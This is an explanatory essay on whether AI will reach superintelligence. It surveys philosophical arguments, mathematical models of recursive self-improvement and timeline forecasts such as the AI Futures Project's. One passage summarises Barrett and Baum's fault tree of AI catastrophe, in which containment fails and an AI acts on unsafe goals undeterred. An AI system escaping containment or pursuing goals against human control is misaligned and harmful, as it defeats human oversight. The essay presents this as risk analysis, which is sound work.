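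Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers can never create machines that exceed the limits of ordinary computation, and that AI therefore can't reach superintelligence. Chalmers replied that superintelligence needn't exceed those limits. If human minds are computational, then mice, apes and Einstein all fall within the same class, and nothing suggests that Einstein was near the top of it.

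The economist Robin Hanson thought Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter, since rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce the same increase in intelligence. Chalmers calculated that a gain of three IQ points per decade would add only 90 points in 300 years, far short of the difference between a human and a mouse. Jesse Prinz expected a catastrophe to come first. Chalmers disputed part of his reasoning but was content to claim that superintelligence will come if no such catastrophe prevents it.

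Chalmers also reported a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. Suppose we train a superteacher who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this, though it has the same form as Good's argument. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better, and that the capacity of the human brain limits what any teacher can achieve. Engineers, unlike teachers, can give an AI more hardware or a new design, but whether this is enough to keep the gains from shrinking is the same question that the proportionality thesis raises.

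Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on that thesis, because he thought the success of his arguments might largely depend on it. However, *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), the preface to the commentaries, credits the AI researcher Igor Aleksander with the worry that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability. Chalmers conceded that he had no knockdown argument that superintelligence is even possible.

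### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that, if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". This argument doesn't require AI to improve AI. He compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where one pours determines which parts fill first, but the whole box fills if the pouring continues. Progress elsewhere eventually makes a neglected technology so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

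The entry *Technological completion conjecture* on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki gives a stronger version that covers every technological capability allowed by the laws of physics. Bostrom's version is easier to defend because it covers only important basic capabilities, so it can be true even if some trivial technologies are never developed.

Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with endless effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continues.

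On the first possibility, he argues that a long series of feasible steps only takes time. A permanent barrier would have to involve something people can't build up gradually, such as an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and whose parts nobody can test separately. He adds that such barriers would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI all at once to keep humanity near its present condition. The need to block all three makes a general technological plateau unlikely, but it gives less support to the claim that superintelligence will come, because a barrier in AI alone might prevent it.

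The sand comparison is also less convincing for the second possibility. It explains why neglect would not keep a technology out of reach forever, but an actively enforced ban is different from neglect. Bostrom argues separately that giving up technological development would have to be global and permanent, lasting tens of thousands of years and beyond.

If superintelligence is possible and counts as an important basic capability, the conjecture implies that people will obtain it if research continues. In terms of hazard rates, the total hazard would grow without limit as research continued. The conjecture doesn't predict when superintelligence would arrive, or whether it would come before or after other powerful technologies. Bostrom thinks the consequences may depend on that order.

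Bostrom points out that obtaining a capability doesn't mean using it. A civilization might learn how to build a superintelligence and decide not to, in which case the conjecture would still be true but there would be no superintelligence. The claim that superintelligence will exist therefore needs the further premise that someone who can build it will.

The conjecture also doesn't show that its own condition, that research continues, will be met. In the same article, Bostrom recalls suggesting that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 percent, meaning a disaster that would destroy intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its future. Not all of that probability counts against superintelligence, because superintelligence might itself cause the disaster. But someone who accepts his figure can't take it for granted that research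 will continue.

### What the human brain proves

Both arguments depend on superintelligence being possible, and the usual evidence for that is the human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, compared it to birds, bats and insects, which were evidence that flight was possible before people managed it. In the same way, brains are strong evidence that a physical system can have human-level intelligence. But they don't show that anything can be far more intelligent than a human, just as birds didn't show that anything could fly faster than sound. To become superintelligent, a human-level machine would need something that brains lack, such as easy copying, greater speed, closer coordination or a better design.

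The argument from copying has the strongest support. Bostrom notes that a digital mind could be copied as quickly as a large piece of software, perhaps in minutes or hours, and that each copy would start with all the original's skills. Available computing power would limit how many copies could run. The copies would also share the original's blind spots, so they could all make the same mistakes.

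Greater speed is well supported too, because the same program generally runs faster on better hardware. In a shorter article also called *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom imagines an emulated mind that experiences a year in an hour, a speedup of nearly 9,000 times. However, Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating mammal brains are now memory and the connections between chips, not raw processing power. Faster thinking also wouldn't shorten experiments that are slow to run.

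Coordination has weaker support, since it remains unclear how much near-identical copies would gain from cooperating.

Together, these three additions could make an AI far more capable. Chalmers imagined a being that accomplishes in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, accomplished in five years. He thought it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, and would come very close to superintelligence even if its methods of thinking were no better than ours. The example is extreme, because five years is about 158 million seconds, so the being would have to work about 158 million times as fast as the whole group did. Much of the Manhattan Project was also spent building factories and producing uranium and plutonium, which can't be done in a second however fast anyone thinks.

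A better-designed mind would think in more effective ways, beyond the gains from running faster or being copied. We have good reasons to expect room for improvement. Shulman and Bostrom explain that natural selection favors intelligence only when its benefits outweigh drawbacks such as a higher demand for energy and slower maturation. Evolution can also get stuck on designs that an engineer would abandon. Chalmers found it very unlikely that evolution had come close to the limit. But we can't tell from this how far above us the limit lies or whether anyone could find a way to reach it, and Bostrom describes qualitative improvements as harder to evaluate than copying and speed. Chalmers's bar for superintelligence depends heavily on better design, and the brain provides less evidence for that than for gains from copying or speed.

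## How AI that improves AI could produce successive steps in capability

Chalmers's proof counts the generations of AI needed to reach superintelligence, but it doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Mathematical models of growth include time, so researchers can use them to work out how capability would rise for a given strength of feedback, and which conclusions depend on that feedback.

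### One equation, three kinds of growth

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which the research organization Forethought published in August, begins with an equation common to many recent models. Let A be some measure of an AI's capability. The rate at which A rises depends on how high it already is:

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is how fast A rises. The constant k sets the overall speed, and the exponent r sets how strongly current capability contributes to further progress.

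If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of progress, so A grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the rate of progress, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. A then grows without limit as a definite date approaches, which mathematicians call a singularity.

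In the table, A starts at 1, and k has the value that makes A double every year when r is 1.

| r | First doubling | 1,000 times the start | 1,000,000 times the start | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 years | 88 years | about 2,880 years | never |
| 1 | 1.00 years | 10 years | 20 years | never |
| 1.5 | 0.85 years | 2.79 years | 2.88 years | 2.89 years |

The first doubling takes about a year in all three cases, so someone who saw only that much would have trouble telling them apart.

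*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes growth below the threshold of 1 as "fizzling out". The phrase can mislead, because when r is 0.5, A still passes a thousand and a million, but takes much longer. Even if r is 0 and A rises by the same amount every year, it eventually passes any given level.

The equation leads to superintelligence whatever the value of r, but it does so without including any ceiling on capability. It therefore isn't evidence that no ceiling exists, or strong support for the view that superintelligence is only a matter of time. Ord notes that diminishing returns can never halt the climb in models of this type, and calls this a byproduct of their simple mathematical form. Diminishing returns do halt it under other rules. For example, if each round yields half the gain of the round before, capability approaches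 a limit.

### Where the exponent comes from

To see what determines r, Ord turns to an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

- A is the level of technology. For AI, recent models take it to be computational efficiency, or how much work an AI can do with a given amount of computing power.
- L is the amount of research labor.
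- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) is at most 1 and reflects duplicated work and poor coordination. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.4 times as fast.
- β (beta) is above 0 and reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. That is always below 1, so each doubling of A takes longer than the last. In Jones's account, technology has still grown exponentially because population growth has increased the number of researchers.

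AI can take over the role of population growth. Suppose AI systems do research as well as people and supply all the labor. The amount of labor is then the computing power C that developers devote to research, multiplied by the efficiency A with which AI uses it, so L = C · A. A new algorithm that lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers doubles L. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

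dA/dt = δ · (C · A)^λ · A^(1 − β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays constant, this equation has the same form as the first, with k = δ · C^λ and r = 1 + λ − β. AI labor adds λ to the exponent, and the growing difficulty of research subtracts β. Each doubling is faster than the last if λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.6, r is 1.2 when β is 0.4 but only 0.7 when β is 0.9. Researchers disagree about which case is closer to the truth, which is an empirical question.

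A one-time doubling of the number of chips would multiply k by 2^λ but leave r unchanged, bringing every date forward without changing the kind of growth. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a feedback loop in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.6, so that r is 0.9 on fixed hardware. If the revenue from every doubling of efficiency led developers to increase their computing power by 32 percent, and the chips arrived without delay, r would rise to 1.1. Software improvements that would slow down on fixed hardware could then speed up.

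The strength of the feedback can also change. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI helps improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall. Another tenfold improvement brings the total to 1.98, and it cannot pass 2 until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will very likely be better at some parts of model training than at others. An acceleration may therefore sustain itself for a while and then stop doing so.

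Since A measures efficiency, Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He thinks the model gives something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But even unlimited efficiency might not make AI better than people at everything. Much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Ord points out that performance may level off in fields without such checks, no matter how much computing power is available. Cunningham and colleagues likewise show that a narrow ability to improve algorithms could accelerate while the broad abilities that matter to the economy do not.

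The term L^λ also assumes that, with enough researchers, progress can be as fast as one likes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He imagines a factory that makes robots and argues that no number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, probably several times over.

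Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, therefore adds another quantity to the model, the technology for dividing up research and combining the results, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research labor grows, the usual conclusions hold. If it lags behind the labor supply but still improves faster than technology in general, an explosion occurs but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell doesn't claim to know which case is right, and says researchers have barely studied the question.

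### From a smooth curve to a staircase

The equations so far describe smooth growth, as if every tiny improvement immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can contribute much to its successor. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an earlier Forethought paper about AI that improves its own software on fixed hardware, treats growth as continuous but acknowledges that it would really come in small steps.

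Ord compares AI improving AI to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 meters apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel from one to the other, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are often too short to hear, so a smooth curve describes them well enough. But the steps matter in AI development, where a round can take months or years.

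Let Aₙ be the capability after n rounds, and let f(Aₙ) be the gain from the next round. Then:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

This is a capability staircase, because the height of each step depends on the level where it starts. If each gain is the square of the current level, capability starting at 1 rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. If capability grew continuously under the same rule, it would become infinite by the end of the first round. On the staircase it never becomes infinite, because each round adds only a finite gain.

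### How quickly the steps would have to shorten

To put dates on the steps, Ord introduces the generation time Tₙ, the time that round n takes. If every round takes half a year, the sequence above passes three million after two and a half years, but it is still finite after a thousand years. It also stays finite if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum, even one second. Capability can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds fit before that date, so the generation time has to shrink toward zero.

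The time each round takes also has to shrink fast enough. Suppose the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on. The total time grows without limit, though slowly, and the first 12,367 rounds take just over ten years. Only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, so there is no singularity. If the rounds instead take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year, 1/8 year and so on, all the rounds together take two years. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the ancient philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.

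The other requirement is that capability must grow without bound. This is easier to satisfy, because each gain can be smaller than the last as long as their sum is infinite. Ord's singularity theorem combines the two requirements: capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum.

A process cannot make up for failing one requirement by exceeding the other. Ord illustrates this with two imaginary processes. One can add dates to both by assuming that the first round takes a year and that A starts at 1.

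- In the process without a singularity, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Capability rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048. After the fourth round, just over two years from the start, it is a number with 620 digits.
- In the process with a singularity, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Capability becomes infinite after about 101 years, but after fifty years it has risen by only about 69.

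Any realistic threshold for superintelligence is finite, so the process without a singularity would probably reach it much sooner. Superintelligence therefore doesn't require a singularity, and showing that a singularity is impossible doesn't refute a prediction of superintelligence. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become literally infinite. Before the date of the singularity, something that the model leaves out must begin to determine how capability grows.

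### Faster than exponential without a singularity

Exponential growth means that capability rises by the same percentage in every period. If the percentage keeps rising, growth is faster than exponential. Such growth does not have to end in a singularity, although it always does under the equation dA/dt = kA^r.

Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. If this pattern continued for a year, with 120 percent growth in the twelfth month, the measure would reach about 310 times its starting value. It would keep growing faster after that but would still be finite in every later month.

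A smooth equation can also produce growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite at any date. If dA/dt = A · log A, with time in years and a starting value of 2, capability A reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. Only a narrow range of smooth equations behaves this way, but such growth is normal when capability rises in steps. If doubling A more than doubles the gain from the next round, growth is faster than exponential, but there is no singularity unless the rounds also shorten toward zero.

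Developers partly decide which of these happens. A company that learns to train models more efficiently, as in Tom Brown's example, can use that efficiency to finish the next step sooner or to make it a larger advance in capability. Such gains could lead to a singularity only if they kept reducing the time each step takes.

Training each new model can take months, which Forethought identified as one of two major obstacles to a software explosion, though it thought more efficient algorithms might keep shortening the training. Ord considers it highly unlikely that training time could keep falling all the way to zero. An AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but this improves only a small part of the system, and the gains would probably soon run out if the model stayed the same. Better methods for the main stage of training take months to develop, and a successor to today's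 most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

Ord also concludes that measurements over a few rounds can provide some evidence about whether a singularity will occur, but cannot settle the matter without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. The outcome depends on the entire future course of the gains and generation times, and a slow stretch now can be followed by a faster one later.

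### Solomonoff's loop with a floor and a ceiling

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) worked out an early model of this kind. He observed that the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He assumed that this pace was proportional to the size of the computer science community, and that machines could one day join it. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the halving time would fall to two years, and the cheaper machines would enlarge the community further.

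Solomonoff started from the time when machines equal to the whole human community would cost $100 million. If people then spent $10 million a year on such machines, his equations reached infinity after about 11 years. With ten times the spending it took 4.6 years, and with a tenth of the spending 21.5 years. He did not take the infinity literally, since infinities in science usually mean that the equations no longer hold. He predicted that the community's capacity would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

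In Ord's simpler version of the model, AI does the work of making computers faster. Every doubling of computing speed doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so the next doubling takes them half as long. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year, then half a year, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years, at which point the speed is infinite.

Now suppose that each round takes at least 0.25 years, perhaps because factories need that long to produce new chips, and that progress stops after ten doublings. Both numbers are arbitrary.

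| Doublings | Speed compared with the start | Date without a floor | Date with a floor of 0.25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.000 years | 2.00 years |
| 2 | 4 | 3.000 years | 3.00 years |
| 3 | 8 | 3.500 years | 3.50 years |
| 4 | 16 | 3.750 years | 3.75 years |
| 5 | 32 | 3.875 years | 4.00 years |
| 6 | 64 | 3.938 years | 4.25 years |
| 8 | 256 | 3.984 years | 4.75 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 years | 5.25 years |

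The floor makes no difference for the first 3.75 years. After that, the rounds stop getting shorter and growth becomes exponential, with speed doubling every three months, or increasing sixteenfold per year. Growth ends after 5.25 years at about 1,000 times the starting speed. It would have ended at the same speed some 15 months earlier without the floor, and after 20 years without any feedback, at a steady two years per doubling.

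Ord considers this kind of sequence quite plausible for AI. Progress would start out exponential at the pace of human research, then accelerate as AI took over more of the work and the rounds became shorter. Once the rounds could get no shorter, progress would continue exponentially at a much faster rate before gradually leveling off. Someone who saw only the accelerating phase might expect a singularity, even though progress would later plateau.

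This model doesn't determine whether 1,024 times the starting speed is enough for superintelligence. If superintelligence requires 500 times the starting speed, it arrives after 5 years. If it requires 2,000 times, it never arrives, although one more doubling would have been enough and would have taken only three months. If it requires a better way of thinking, as it probably does under Chalmers's definition, extra speed might never be enough. Whether superintelligence arrives in this example depends on what it requires and where the ceiling is, and the feedback affects only when it arrives.

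### Feedback that changes the date but not the ceiling

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, studies the relation between feedback and ceilings more generally. His central quantity is the recursive reproduction number:

R = χa / σ

- a is the recursive gain, or how strongly an improvement in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later AI research if nothing held it back.
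- χ (chi) is the fraction of this gain, between 0 and 1, that survives testing, integration and deployment and actually benefits the next system.
- σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress becomes harder.

R works much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. The effect of a small extra improvement grows from round to round if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. In Jones's equation with AI labor, the corresponding ratio is λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when r is above 1.

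R can pass 1 without a dramatic change in the technology. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It, illustrates this with nuclear fission. Adding a little uranium can raise the average number of new neutrons per neutron from just below one to just above it. The physics of each collision stays the same, but a reaction that would have died out now keeps growing. AI that passes the threshold might attract less notice at first. Burtsev shows that growth just above it can be hard to distinguish from ordinary acceleration, while plentiful money and computing power can produce rapid progress even when R is below 1.

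Here too, the speed of growth depends on generation time, the length of each round. However much effort researchers put into a round, an extra improvement can grow by at most a factor of R per round. If R is 2 and a round takes half a year, the improvement can at most double every six months. To make it grow faster, developers would have to shorten the round or raise R.

Companies can pass the threshold together even if none passes it alone. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.8 from its own work and gains another 0.3 from the other's. The reproduction number for the pair is then 1.1, so improvements that would fade within either company can grow as they pass between the two.

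Burtsev compares several strengths of feedback. He measures capability on a scale from 0 (today's level) to 1 (a fixed limit), with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. He assumes that an improvement takes half a year to benefit further research and that progress becomes harder as capability approaches the limit. He used expert surveys to set the time to AGI without feedback at 24 years, but chose the other values to illustrate different kinds of growth, so the resulting dates are not forecasts.

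| Recursive gain a | Highest value of R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.35 | 74.13 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.90 | 24.73 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.40 | 11.08 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.50 | 4.95 |

With a gain of 0.5, R stays far below 1, the threshold at which the feedback would sustain itself. The feedback still brings AGI forward by 2.7 years and superintelligence by about 22 years. The effect is larger for superintelligence because reaching it takes more progress, over which the benefits of feedback accumulate. AI's contribution to AI research can therefore matter even if the evidence shows that it falls short of the threshold.

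With a gain of 3, R rises from 0.75 to just above 1, then falls back below 1 well before AGI. Even this brief period above 1 leaves capability permanently ahead of where it would have been, and superintelligence arrives about 71 years earlier than without feedback. With a gain of 15, superintelligence arrives less than six months after AGI. But capability has an upper limit of 1 in all of these cases. As it approaches that limit, σ grows without bound and R falls toward zero, however strong the feedback was at first.

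Superintelligence arrives even in the row without feedback because Burtsev set its threshold below the limit and assumed that research would continue at full effort for as long as necessary. If he had set the threshold at 0.9 instead of 0.8, the wait without feedback would have been 216 years. If he had set it above 1, superintelligence would never have arrived in any row. Someone who used the table to argue that superintelligence is only a matter of time would be relying on these two assumptions, not on the feedback.

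In Burtsev's account, the limit applies to one research paradigm, and a new architecture, training method or theory could raise it. That would immediately make progress easier and increase R, so self-amplifying growth could restart after it had ended. The result would be a larger-scale staircase, with each new paradigm allowing another rise in capability. In these scenarios, stronger feedback brings AI to a paradigm's limit sooner, but the equations don't determine whether anyone will find the next paradigm.

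## What turns a model of growth into a forecast

In Burtsev's scenarios, superintelligence arrives after anything from 5 to 96 years, and none of these results is wrong, because each follows from the numbers Burtsev chose. A structural model like this one is an account of how parts interact that shows what follows if its assumptions hold. A forecast gives a probability that a defined event will happen, usually by a stated date. To turn a model into a forecast, someone has to add four things:

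- Measured parameters. The growth equations lead to acceleration or slowdown depending on a single exponent, so a forecaster needs evidence about its value.
- Evidence that the model holds over the whole range. The measurements come from today's AI, but the forecast concerns much more capable systems, for which the exponent may be different.
- A probability for each way of stopping. An equation with no term for a war or a ban treats both as impossible.
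- A defined event and a date. Without them, nobody can tell whether the forecast came true.

The last of these is harder than it looks. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all. The author wishes it were more precise and came with intermediate predictions, and so tries to define the event sharply enough to check.

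### A fault tree without probabilities

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree to show how superintelligence could lead to a catastrophe such as human extinction. Engineers also use this kind of diagram for nuclear power plants. The catastrophe is at the top, and below it are the conditions that would produce it, joined by AND where all are necessary and by OR where any one is enough.

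Six conditions must all hold: superintelligence through recursive self-improvement is possible, people build an AI capable of it, containment fails, people fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI does not make its goals safe by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on them.

Only part of this diagram bears on whether superintelligence will exist. Containment, for example, includes both limits that stop an AI from improving itself and restrictions on what a finished superintelligence can do. If people built a superintelligence and kept it confined, they would avoid the catastrophe in the diagram, but superintelligence would still exist.

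Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on the conditions, so their diagram gives neither a probability nor a date. They explain that many of the conditions are highly uncertain and that rigorous estimates would take much more research. With such estimates, they write, the model could support technology forecasts as well as risk analysis. Even without them, people can use it to see which early events to watch for and where they could intervene. The model also lists the possibility of superintelligence as a condition that might not hold, whereas people who argue that superintelligence is inevitable often take its possibility for granted.

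### A theorem with a minimum rate

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) goes further and proves that superintelligence follows under certain conditions. Its scale is modeled on the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilizations by the energy they can use. It ranks AI systems by autonomy and breadth, from AAI-0 (fixed automation of office routines) to AAI-4 (full AGI) and AAI-5 (superintelligence).

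The scale includes a self-improvement coefficient, κ (kappa), which is the growth in capability per unit of resources that the AI uses on its own initiative. Chojecki proves that an AI at AAI-3, which he calls a "baby AGI", will reach AAI-5 with finite resources, assuming that its rate of improvement never falls below some positive minimum.

A made-up example shows why that minimum matters. Suppose the AI is 0.4 points short of the top level and gains at least 0.01 points from each unit of resources. It then needs at most 0.4/0.01 = 40 units. Now suppose instead that the first unit yields 0.02 points, twice as much, but each further unit yields 10 percent less than the one before. The gains never stop, but their total never exceeds 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 points, half of what the AI needs.

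The theorem is valid, but its assumption already contains most of its conclusion. If each unit of resources yields at least a fixed amount of progress all the way to the top, progress cannot hit a ceiling along the way or be stopped by diminishing returns. Chalmers's proof depends on a fixed factor δ in the same way.

A positive minimum isn't necessary, because gains, like hazard rates, can shrink toward zero slowly enough that their total still grows without limit. If the nth unit of resources yields 0.02/n points, the AI reaches the top after about 270 million units. That number is also finite, but a finite amount may be far more than anyone will ever have. Chojecki's theorem also doesn't give the probability that people will keep supplying resources.

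The scale could be more useful to forecasters for measuring improvement. After an AI revises itself, Chojecki compares its change in score with that of a frozen copy, so that an easier test doesn't look like progress. If the revised system rises from 0.60 to 0.68 while the frozen copy rises from 0.60 to 0.62, he credits the revision with 0.06. He also scores how far the AI proposed, carried out and checked the revision without people. Measurements like these could show that κ is positive now, but not that it will stay above a minimum at levels no AI has reached. Chojecki's experiments also use synthetic data.

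### Dates that move

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, attaches dates to its model. It became known for Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. The group defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and it tracks three earlier milestones:

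- An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to code.
- A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so good that a company would sooner rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

These are better defined than "powerful AI", although nobody can observe directly what a company would rather do.

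*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a simple way to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. The method uses u, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, and assumes that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals until u reaches the level of an automated coder. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that u was 2, that u − 1 doubled every 5 months and that an automated coder would need u = 20. On those estimates, u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

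The date is only as reliable as these three numbers. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group calculated from surveys of Anthropic's employees after a correction, the date is earlier, in November 2027. If AI sped up engineers by a factor of only 1.2 in August, it is later, in about May 2029. Kokotajlo treated a factor of 1.04 as something like a lower bound, while the employees' own estimates averaged 4. The calculation also assumes that the doublings continue until the forecast date and has no term for anything that might stop them.

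The group has revised its dates in both directions:

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 is the most likely year, but the authors' medians are somewhat later |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | 3 to 5 years later than in the group's previous model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, Eli Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030 |
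| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives 50 percent before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors think it likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | Authors give 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |

The change of model alone delayed the forecast date by years in December 2025. A blogger called titotal had published a long critique of the old model. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes a few mistakes but rejects most of the criticisms. The group then replaced the model anyway, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the delay to lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automatic.

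New evidence prompted the revision in April. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI had improved at programming faster than the group expected, and Kokotajlo had lowered his bar for an automated coder because a new Claude model impressed him. The first reason concerns how fast AI is progressing, and the second how much more progress is needed.

The November revision was the largest of the year. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, the probability of a factor that high by November had been less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the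 most aggressive. The estimate is uncertain. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, notes that METR's figure for the overall speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions.

Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of updating. They kept only the runs of their old model that matched the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Keeping only the matching runs is reasonable if the model is roughly right. But it relies on runs that were very unlikely under the model, and they were already looking for reasons why the model had been wrong.

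Forecasters who change their dates in response to evidence deserve more trust than those who never do, but the revisions also suggest how wide the uncertainty should be. The authors allow for errors they cannot identify. In August, Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave about a 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent.

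The forecasts also leave out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. Before August, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for government intervention. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, while some contributors assumed that they did not. Since then, its forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group considers this more informative than guessing how likely a slowdown is. It has also called for a slowdown, so its dates do not imply that the events it forecasts are unavoidable.

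### Multiplying the stages

To include the ways of stopping, a forecaster can divide the path to superintelligence into stages and give each one a probability, on the condition that the earlier stages have succeeded. With invented numbers:

- The probability that AI comes to do most AI research is 0.9.
- If it does, the probability that the feedback is strong enough is 0.6.
- If it is, the probability that there is no technical ceiling below superintelligence is 0.8.
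- If there is none, the probability that people make no lasting decision to stop is 0.7.

The probability that all four stages succeed is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.30. So someone can think each stage is more likely than not to succeed and still think the whole path is unlikely.

This is the probability of only one path, though. Superintelligence could also come from scaling or a new paradigm, without a strong feedback loop. Suppose such a second route has a 0.5 chance of success when the first fails. Adding this one assumption raises the total to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5, or about 0.65, more than double the estimate for the first path alone.

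Whether 0.5 is reasonable depends on why the first route failed. The probabilities above imply the following:

| Why the first route fails | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI never does most AI research | 0.10 |
| The feedback is too weak | 0.36 |
| There is a technical ceiling | 0.11 |
| People decide to stop for good | 0.13 |

A new paradigm could well succeed where the feedback was too weak. It would not get around a ban that covered all routes, and it might hit the same ceiling. If the second route has a 0.5 chance in the first two cases and none in the other two, the total is about 0.53 instead of 0.65.

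Critics of this method say that it makes almost anything look improbable. Ten stages with a probability of 0.9 each give a combined probability of 0.35, and a forecaster can always find more stages. People also hesitate to assign probabilities close to 1, even when they should. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave Trump a 50 percent chance of surviving each one and arrived at about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't prove that 2 percent was wrong. But a candidate who survives the early stages has shown strengths that help in the later ones, so the later probabilities should have been higher.

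If AI takes over most AI research, that is evidence that it can handle difficult and varied work, which should raise the probability that it will improve further. A forecaster who estimates the later stages from today's evidence, without assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded, will underestimate the probability that all of them succeed.

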